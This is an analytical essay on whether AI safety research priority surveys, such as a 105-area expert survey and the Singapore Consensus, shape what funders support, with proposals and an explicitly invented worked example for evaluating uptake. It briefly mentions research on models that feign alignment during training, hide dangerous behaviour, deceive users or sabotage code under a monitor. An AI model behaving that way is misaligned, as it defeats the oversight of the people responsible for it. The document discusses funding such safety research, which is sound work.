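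There is a good case for funding both targeted and untargeted research, but little evidence on how to divide the money between them. In the years that Hegde and Sampat studied, grants that NIH steered towards particular diseases made up less than a third of its total. That share resulted from many separate decisions by staff and Congress, and nobody has shown that a fifth or a half would have served patients worse.

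## What followed AI safety priority surveys

AI safety researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers never intended. They test models for dangerous abilities, try to train them to behave as intended, and build tools to monitor them in use. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, while philanthropies and governments mostly fund work outside those companies.

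Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives far more to AI safety than any other philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are often estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, more than twice as much as the ten other funders listed combined. If priority lists influence funding at all, they should do so fairly easily in AI safety, because a list that persuaded a few people at Coefficient Giving could redirect a large part of the philanthropic money. By comparison, a list of childhood cancer priorities in Britain has to reach dozens of charities.

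### A survey that scored 105 research areas

The exercise most like those in health came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical safety work into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 researchers they invited rated the areas they knew.

For each area, respondents said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These areas came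 top (the number of raters is in brackets):

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
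| Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities. Theoretical work on why machine learning succeeds ranked near the bottom. Several kinds of security work, such as controlling access to a model, scored high for importance but low for tractability because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

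The tractability question improves on the standard CHNRI criteria, none of which attaches a sum of research money to a question. But the 546 assessments average only about five per area, and four of the top five areas had just three or four raters. If one of the three raters who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, that area would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated them. The published top 15 also includes two areas that averaged below 4 for tractability, although the stated rule required at least 4 on both measures.

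Respondents also mostly rated the areas they specialised in, such as cybersecurity or interpretability, whereas WHO's newborn scorers were all given the same 205 questions. A field whose members rated their own work generously would therefore rank higher. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written prominent papers in each area, so self-selection is at least as much of a worry as in the newborn exercise. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether people favoured their own projects. The team asks readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many, which seems right.

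### Lists from Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is better known but isn't a ranking. It sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Eight senior researchers drafted it from earlier research agendas, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented in writing and at a meeting on 26 April 2025.

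Almost any technical safety project would fit one of those three areas, so a funder's projects could all match the Consensus even if the funder had never read it. Similarly, nearly every US autism project matched the autism committee's plan. The more specific topics within each area would make a better test of the Consensus's influence, but the document does not rank them against each other.

The organisers repeated the exercise in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. It also highlights work that recent events have made more urgent, including defences against misuse, safety for models that anyone can download, and tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. The organisers again used drafting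 and comment, without scores. No chapter is about whether funders took up the 2025 priorities.

For some of the 2026 priorities, the amount of new research would be a poor measure of success. On AI-generated sexual abuse images, for example, the contributors consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't remove. The number of new papers could rise for years without more developers adopting these measures.

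### Other rankings from 2026

A smaller exercise on AI security did produce rankings. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed senior experts, then had 14 workshop participants score the most promising ideas for importance. Seven other experts judged how hard each idea would be to carry out. The team combined importance, difficulty and how much work others were already doing into a cost-effectiveness score.

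A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, and a shared online library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two items made both top tens, so a funder's agenda would depend heavily on which table they read. Many of the items are policies or institutions rather than research. The second most cost-effective item was a set of specifications for rigorous security testing. Three of the authors work for an organization that sells such testing. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and reviewers with no financial stake checked the recommendations.

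The two scored exercises agree on at least one subject, confidential computing, which protects a model's code and data inside secure hardware while it runs. It ranked fourth for importance in the security exercise but missed that exercise's cost-effectiveness list. In the IAPS survey, it was among the areas with high importance and much lower tractability. The agreement between these two small groups is mildly reassuring, but they were not wholly separate. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave feedback on the IAPS survey, contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus and co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*.

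In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 people who lead or advise organisations in the field, all attending a summit on existential risk, where the community should put more or fewer resources. When asked to pick up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15%.

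In the IAPS survey, by contrast, 52 of 53 respondents found at least one technical area both important and worth more money. The two results are compatible because IAPS asked technical researchers only about technical work. The summit question was also ambiguous, as one commenter pointed out, because "more" could mean a bigger total or a bigger share of a fixed total. The commenter added that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and had shown them memos promoting some of the winning causes. An organiser replied that many attendees had formed their views long before the summit.

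The largest exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was a Delphi study that asked 272 experts how severe various risks were and who should deal with them. It did not rank research or ask which remedies would work, so a funder who wanted to act on it would still have to work out which studies could reduce the worst risks.

### What funders' calls show

We found no evaluation of uptake from any of these exercises, so the available evidence is what funders have published about their own calls. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. *The Alignment Project* describes a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with money from other governments, companies and philanthropies. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. In *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy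 AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic research, offered grants in two ranges, up to $1 million and from $1 million to over $5 million. In *Build something important*, Coefficient Giving describes initiatives it wants someone to start.

| Call | Timing | Does it credit an exercise? | Match with the IAPS top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 21 areas | Closed 15 April 2025, before either 2025 list came out | No | Two: tests for deception, and monitoring of agents |
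| The Alignment Project | Announced 30 July 2025, after both 2025 lists | Not in the overview of its priorities | Monitoring of agents fits; weapons and cyber tests seem to fall outside |
| Schmidt Sciences | Closed 17 May 2026, the day before the second Singapore meeting | Not known | Too broad to say |
| Coefficient Giving's initiatives | 2026 | Credits its own grantmakers | Not known |

Open Philanthropy's call overlaps with the survey's priorities, but the survey can't have influenced it. Two of the call's areas concern models that pretend to share their developers' aims during training and models that hide dangerous behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as existing funding for an area in their top 15. A separate Open Philanthropy call, on tests of AI capabilities, covered the survey's top-ranked area and was also out by April 2025. Someone who compared the survey with grants made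 in 2025 without checking the dates could easily credit the survey with money that Open Philanthropy had already offered.

Funding may even have influenced the survey results, since researchers might rate an area highly partly because the field's biggest funder has been paying people to work on it. Open Philanthropy drew up its list of 21 areas with technical advisers and described it as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It said the list was not meant to name the objectively most important directions. It welcomed proposals outside the list but gave priority to those within it.

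The Alignment Project's timing is more consistent with influence from these exercises. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) appeared about two months after the IAPS survey and three after the first Singapore meeting, but a fund with so many backers probably took longer than that to arrange. The overview in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want further ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and mentions neither the survey nor the Consensus. UK AISI explains that the agenda covers some subjects in more detail than others mostly because of what its staff and collaborators have worked on so far.

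Any resemblance between the funders' calls and the Singapore Consensus would be hard to interpret, because the funders helped to write it. Their calls would probably resemble it even if nobody consulted it again. The 2025 draft drew on UK AISI's own research priorities, and its contributors included three UK AISI staff. People from Schmidt Sciences and from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder that also backs the Alignment Project, contributed too.

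The fourth area in the 2026 Consensus, society's resilience, raises the same difficulty. UK AISI had a grants programme on that subject before either Singapore meeting, and Open Philanthropy's call mentions it as another source of money. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each from this programme. Those grants match a 2026 priority, but the programme that funds them is older than the priority.

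### Funders that look for their own gaps

Coefficient Giving has since moved further from open calls. It closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026 because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. A 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how staff identify something the field lacks, recruit a founder and help set up a new organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an appeal for such founders. The recruitment post says many critical gaps had drawn no good applications. The Dutch Burns Foundation found the same with itching scars.

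A priority list could enter this process when staff decide what counts as a gap. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes training placements with the funder's technical team, says trainees may write up possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They may also draft sections of future calls after reading the literature and gathering outside opinions. The IAPS survey scored two of those three qualities, so it would be an obvious source to consult. It is unknown whether anyone at Coefficient Giving has used it.

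A lack of money may be less of an obstacle here than it was in Zambia. Giving $10 million to each of the top 15 areas in the IAPS survey would cost $150 million over two years, and Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. According to the recruitment post, the funder is short of staff to investigate grants, and a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. One commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups could spend more money usefully but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, while others were waiting for staff to review them. If that is right, a ranking of topics solves only a small part of the funder's problem, because staff would still have to find founders and vet proposals.

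The same event can also influence both funders and the people who write priority lists. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than earlier models. The recruitment post opens with it as a reason for urgency, and about two months later the 2026 Singapore Consensus used it to justify more research on cyber defence. If grants for cyber defence grow in 2027, the growth will match the list, but the model alone might have been enough to cause it.

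IAPS has at least tried to get its survey used, citing it in a submission on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research as part of its case for advising on the plan's goals. Many health partnerships run out of money before they reach that stage. Evidence that the survey was used would have to come from the plan itself or from the agencies that award grants under it.

### Counts of research by topic

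An evaluator would also need to know what the field was studying before the lists appeared. *Whose Safety?* (2026) provides the most useful count. It classified 2,182 safety papers published from 2020 to 2025, nearly all at machine learning and language-processing venues.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
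| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Everything else | 601 | 27.5% |

Most of these papers came out before the two 2025 lists could have affected them. The field was already moving from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them, but the six-year average doesn't show this. Anyone evaluating the lists later would have to compare individual years, or they might attribute to a list a shift that began in 2022. They would also have to sort the papers again, because the three largest categories don't correspond to the IAPS areas. Tests for dangerous abilities, which dominated the survey's top ten, are not a separate category among the three.

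The same count is more helpful for detecting growth in research that barely exists. Over six years, only about 1% of the safety papers studied people (roughly 22 papers), 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems (roughly 17) and 0.4% audited a system (roughly 9). The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for real-world trials of how AI affects mental health, and even a few dozen such trials would noticeably raise these numbers.

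*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) instead sorts the field by research agenda. The table on its website, Shallow Review, gives the number of papers, estimated full-time staff and known funders for many agendas. Work on strange behaviour in language models, for example, has nine papers and between 5 and 20 staff. The table includes blog posts and company reports that a search of conference papers would miss. But staffing on that agenda could triple and stay within the estimated range, so the staff figures would show only very large changes. *Brainrot* (2026) tracks publications at AI venues from 2022 to 2025 by type of concern, such as discrimination and hate speech, which suits a list of harms better than a list of technical methods.

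These are all counts of research output, and no comparable count of grants by topic has turned up. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives totals for each funder but doesn't divide them by subject. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a single figure for 2024, $168 million committed across technical safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field. Data for a portfolio analysis do exist, since the bulletin found 226 grants from 2025 in Coefficient Giving's public records and 89 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances. Coefficient Giving also makes unpublished grants, whose total value the bulletin could not establish.

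## How an AI safety survey could be followed through and tested

The IAPS survey would be the easiest of the AI safety exercises to follow through, because it ranks separate research areas and its respondents judged what $10 million would achieve in each. Health charities and funders have tried most of the steps that could connect such a ranking to grants. The evidence for targeted calls is fairly strong, because Myers compared winners with losers, but the evidence for the other steps comes mainly from interviews and individual cases.

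### Before the survey opens

Before anyone knows the results, an organiser should ask a funder to promise a response. The funder need only promise to state, within six months, whether it will fund, already funds, or declines to fund work on each of the top 20 priorities, and why. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, or UK AISI (for the Alignment Project) could make this promise.

British health research has a standing arrangement of this kind. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidance for the NHS and recommends research where evidence is missing. NIHR reviews all of this guidance and advertises calls for the recommended research. The process still wasn't fast, so the two bodies later added a rolling call to shorten the wait and take up more recommendations.

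Such a promise means little if the person who makes it doesn't control the budget, which was the problem at ZonMw in the Netherlands. A funder that has promised to respond also has a reason to steer the survey's priorities towards what it already supports. As a safeguard, before the survey opens, the funder could deposit a dated list of the calls and grants it is planning. Nobody could then credit the survey with a grant on that list, even if it funds one of the survey's priorities. The newborn exercise would be much easier to judge if its donors had done this.

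The list also needs an owner. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* describes a network that based its research agenda on its 2015 list for about ten years, while the cellulitis list had no organisation to promote it. According to Staley and Crowe, the MS Society's trustees knew the ten priorities and wanted staff to report against them. IAPS could own its list if somebody funded a part-time post for a year or two after publication.

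An owner that competes for grants may promote the priorities that suit it. One charity leader interviewed by Staley and Crowe preferred to split the work, with university researchers leading the exercise and applying for money while the charity lobbied funders. In AI safety, a research group such as Redwood Research could supply the technical knowledge and IAPS could lobby funders. Even then, an owner that hopes for a grant from Coefficient Giving may hesitate to report that Coefficient Giving ignored the list.

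### From a topic to a call

Monitoring AI agents came fourth in the IAPS survey, but hundreds of different projects would fit that description. A workshop could narrow it to a question specific enough for a funder to compare bids. For example, when an AI agent writes code on a company's servers, does a monitor that reads both its reasoning and its actions catch more sabotage than one that reads only its actions, at the same rate of false alarms?

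The cystic fibrosis partnership did this work thoroughly. After publishing its list of ten priorities, it explored four of them through online surveys and focus groups, according to the James Lind Alliance. It then asked patients and clinicians to rank eight specific trial questions, and asked patients how likely they would be to take part in each trial.

Rowbotham, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *A refresh of the top 10 research priorities in cystic fibrosis*, report that the original list led to at least £23 million of research funding in the UK, and that its first priority, on simplifying treatment, led directly to the CF-STORM trial. Some of them had run the original partnership, and they don't estimate how much funding the field would have received without the list.

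A funder can do part of this work itself. A notice from Edinburgh Neuroscience shows how NIHR handled four priorities from the 2025 palliative care list. One was how to meet the needs of people who live alone or are socially isolated. NIHR suggested evaluating ways to reduce the physical, cognitive and emotional effects of isolation on patients and carers. This suggestion is still broad, but a researcher can tell from it what sort of proposal NIHR wants.

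UK AISI could host similar workshops for AI safety, and the MATS trainees placed with Coefficient Giving already write up possible projects. The main danger is that experts will turn each topic into the study they were about to propose, so some participants should have no plans to apply for funding. The survey could also ask each respondent to explain in a sentence what they meant by a high score, so participants can check the workshop's question against those reasons.

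The next step is a funding call with money reserved for the question. British practice is often looser. For example, NIHR gives priority to applications that answer a themed call, according to a University of Worcester funding page. This kind of preference can influence decisions without a separate budget.

UK AISI or Schmidt Sciences could reserve part of a funding round for two or three listed questions. Coefficient Giving is limited more by staff to investigate grants than by money, so it might do better to reserve staff time, for instance by giving one grantmaker three months to find people for a neglected priority. Either approach could attract too few good applicants, or only people who have already planned their projects. One partnership leader told Staley and Crowe that after a broad call "you will get back what they are already doing". Narrow questions reduce that risk but also attract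 fewer bids, so any unspent money should return to the open competition after a fixed date.

### Grant forms and a dated recount

Funders can record which priority each application addresses, as some charities already do. According to Staley and Crowe, one charity also asks its lay members to consider the Top 10 when an application is borderline. AI safety funders could do the same and note each time a priority changes a decision. Unlike a record of which priority an application addresses, those notes would be direct evidence that the priorities influenced funding.

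Applicants would answer more honestly after the funding decision, when their answers can no longer affect it. A funder could then ask both successful and rejected applicants when they first planned the project, whether they had seen the list by then, and what they would otherwise have proposed. Some would still flatter the funder, but the answers would be more useful than a count of ticked boxes.

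A recount then shows what happened to every question, including those that nobody applied to study. Marie Curie's work on the 83 questions from the 2015 palliative care partnership is a good example. A staff member chose keywords for each question and searched a national database of research grants, working part-time for about six months. Fifteen questions had little or no funding, and four on bereavement had none. Marie Curie's *Does current palliative and end of life care research match the priorities* used grants from 2014, before the list appeared, so it provides a baseline. *Learnings from a portfolio analysis* later sorted NIHR and Marie Curie grants from 2011 to 2018, which includes years before and after the list appeared.

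The owner of a list of AI safety priorities could commit to recounting the grants on each topic after 12 and 24 months and publishing the results, whatever they are. The recounts would miss unpublished grants, but a funder could report how many of these it had made on each topic without naming the recipients.

A recount can also influence the funding it measures. Marie Curie used its mapping to choose topics for a themed call, and NIHR referred to the same mapping in its own call a few years later. That was a good use of the work, but some later funding may therefore be due to the map of gaps rather than the ranking. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could withhold the baseline map until the first recount.

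### Research inside AI companies

Grant calls do not direct the research that AI companies fund themselves. Health research offers little guidance on how a priority list might do so, because the JLA excludes companies from its exercises. AI companies have more reason than drug companies to follow a priority list, since the failures on a safety list could occur in their own products, but they may still prefer topics that help them release their next model.

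A company could publish the share of its safety staff and computing power that goes to each listed topic. To be useful, the report would need figures for the years before the list, and fixed definitions so that the company couldn't count routine product testing as safety research or choose categories so broad that everything fits. If the company has good reasons to withhold details of its security work, the report should give that work as a single total.

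Companies can also respond to a priority by giving researchers access to their models. Most of the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used small models that anyone can download. But the researchers also trained an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and its scores on the ten failures they studied approached those of the released model. No outsider could have done that without Anthropic's help. A company could offer such a model to the winners of an outside funding call, provided that the funder, not the company, picks them.

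Jointly funded posts would bring outside researchers into the company. Mixed teams already exist. For example, Chen belonged to a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley. A philanthropy could pay half the salary of someone who works on a listed priority inside a company and has a written right to publish. The philanthropy might end up paying for work the company would have staffed anyway. To check this, the company could deposit its hiring plans in advance, as a funder would deposit its planned grants. An evaluator should also count these posts separately, because a change in company research may be unrelated to grants.

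### How long a list stays valid

CHNRI exercises usually look ten years ahead, and some health lists last about that long. The palliative care list lasted a decade before Marie Curie and its partners replaced it, partly because the health system had changed since the pandemic, as *Research Priorities* explains.

The cystic fibrosis list became outdated sooner. Within about five years of publication, many patients had gained access to drugs that act on the faulty protein behind the disease. When the partnership repeated the exercise, six of the ten priorities were new. The drugs may not explain all of the change, because the second exercise also let academic researchers take part and a different group made the final choice.

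NIHR's *Research for Patient Benefit* (2025) accepts research recommendations from NICE guidance only if the guidance was issued or updated in the last five years, but it sets no age limit for James Lind Alliance (JLA) priorities. It particularly welcomed work on priorities from a digital mental health partnership set up in 2018, before the pandemic moved many services online. The JLA advises partnerships to count an evidence review as up to date only if it is less than three years old. By that standard, somebody should check after three years whether a listed question is still unanswered.

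Even three years may be too long for parts of AI safety. The IAPS survey closed in March 2025, and 17 months later Chen and colleagues showed that AI agents could do some of the field's research. The study covered ten AI failures that standard tests can already measure, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model, and using the scores to improve their next attempt.

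The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and could not test and revise it. But five agents at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200. When costs change like this, a score for what $10 million would achieve over two years can become outdated very quickly.

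Other priorities should last longer. The agents could make progress only because someone had built good tests, and Chen and colleagues envisage people choosing or building the tests while agents search for methods. Three of the top five areas in the IAPS survey concern tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, so automation may have made those areas more valuable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on such tasks could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. If so, a hard priority could attract hundreds of papers and remain unsolved, yet look well covered to anyone counting papers.

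It therefore makes sense to give each priority its own review date. A problem with good tests might need a new rating every six to twelve months, and one without them every two or three years. Funders would also have to move faster than health funders normally do. NIHR's call opened in March 2025, with final decisions due a year later, and each project can last up to three years. On that timetable, a question from the IAPS survey might not have an answer until 2029.

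A priority that nobody funded because agents had solved it is not a failure of follow-through, so the recount needs a separate category for questions that no longer need money. The people who assign questions to this category should not know which questions received a workshop or call.

### An evaluation with invented numbers

Suppose that a survey ranks 40 research questions and publishes the top 20 as its priorities. An evaluator counts how many questions in each half had at least one active grant in the year before publication, and again two years after it:

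| Questions | Funded before | Funded after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1st to 20th | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Ranked 21st to 40th | 5 | 9 | +4 |

The organisers could truthfully announce that 14 of their 20 priorities (70%) had funding, but six of those already had it, so eight gained it. Four of the questions that missed the list also gained funding. If four of the top 20 would have gained it without being listed, the list's estimated effect is 8 − 4 = 4 questions.

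That estimate assumes that both halves would have grown equally without the list. They might not have, since experts tend to favour topics that are already attracting attention. Counts from several earlier years would help check this. If the top 20 had been gaining funding faster than the rest for three years before the survey, some or all of the four questions would be due to that trend.

Chance is a larger problem. At follow-up, 70% of the top 20 had funding and 45% of the next 20 did, a gap of 25 percentage points. Treating the questions as independent, the standard error of the gap is

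√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points.

A rough 95% range runs from 5 points in favour of the lower half to 55 points in favour of the top half. The estimate of four extra questions is about as uncertain, with a standard error of at least 2.8 questions, so the true effect could be zero or nine. One list of this size cannot settle the matter, even with a careful count of the grants.

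Comparing only the questions close to the cut-off, say those ranked 16th to 25th, would make the two groups more alike but leave only five questions in each. This comparison suits a scored survey better than a JLA workshop. In the IAPS survey, one rater changing their mind could move an area several places, so which of two neighbouring areas ranks higher is partly luck. In the paediatric emergency workshop, the questions on either side of the top-ten cut-off differ because participants concentrated on arguing about which should be in or out.

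### Drawing lots between near-tied priorities

A lottery would remove most of the doubt about whether the two groups were alike. The organisers would take priorities with nearly equal scores, pair those on similar subjects with similar amounts of existing funding, and toss a coin for each pair. One priority in each pair would get a workshop or a funding call, and the other would stay on the published list without extra help. No funder can follow up every priority at once, so the lottery need not reduce the total amount of help. The priorities not chosen could get help after the recount.

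This would test only the follow-through, because both questions in each pair appear on the published list. To test the effect of the list itself, the organisers would have to randomly leave some equally rated questions out of it. That is harder to defend, because they would be hiding results that respondents gave their time to produce.

Workshops would make a more informative test than calls, because any grant that follows a workshop still depends on someone choosing to apply and someone else choosing to fund the work. If a funder reserves $2 million for a question and then spends it, that question will have a grant, so the evaluator learns little from finding one. For a call, the evaluator should instead count the work that other funders support on the question and check whether the winners would have done the research anyway.

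To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 45% and 70%, the test would need about 58 questions in each group. Six exercises that each supplied 20 near-tied questions would be enough. If the true difference were only 10 points, from 45% to 55%, the test would need nearly 400 in each group. AI safety has too few ranked lists for even the smaller test, so the organisers would have to pool several years of surveys, drawing lots separately within each survey.

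The test could start sooner in health research, which has far more priority lists. NIHR could choose the priorities it highlights in its rolling call at random from a larger set it considered equally suitable. Each round would then add data to the trial at little cost. The result would not transfer exactly to AI safety, where a few funders hold most of the money, but it would show whether highlighting priorities in this way can change what gets funded at all.

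### Spillover and blind coding

Related questions can affect each other's funding. A workshop on tests for deception might inspire a project on monitoring agents, which would raise funding for the comparison group and hide part of the workshop's effect. With a fixed budget, the comparison group can instead lose funding to the listed questions, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose that without the list, the upper half in the invented example would have ended with 12 funded questions and the lower half with 11. If the list moved two grants from the lower half to the upper half, the counts would become 14 and 9, as in the table. The evaluator would estimate an effect of four questions, although only two gained funding, two others lost it, and the total stayed at 23.

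Reporting the total as well as the gap would reveal that kind of shift if the evaluator had a good estimate of what the total would otherwise have been. To limit spillover of ideas, organisers could put closely related questions into groups and draw lots between groups. This would require a larger trial, because questions in the same group may have similar outcomes. If the three questions in each group nearly always had the same outcome, 60 questions would provide little more information than 20.

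Whoever matches grants to questions can also bias the result, because many grants only partly fit a priority. The coders should see the questions in random order, without knowing their ranks or which ones received help. Someone else should remove dates, funders' names and any mention of the survey from the grant summaries, and mix the grants from before and after it. Two people would then code every grant separately, and a third would settle their disagreements before anyone revealed the groups. Some coders will recognise a well-known priority or guess a grant's date from the AI model it names. Asking the coders to guess each question's group at the end would show how well the blinding worked.
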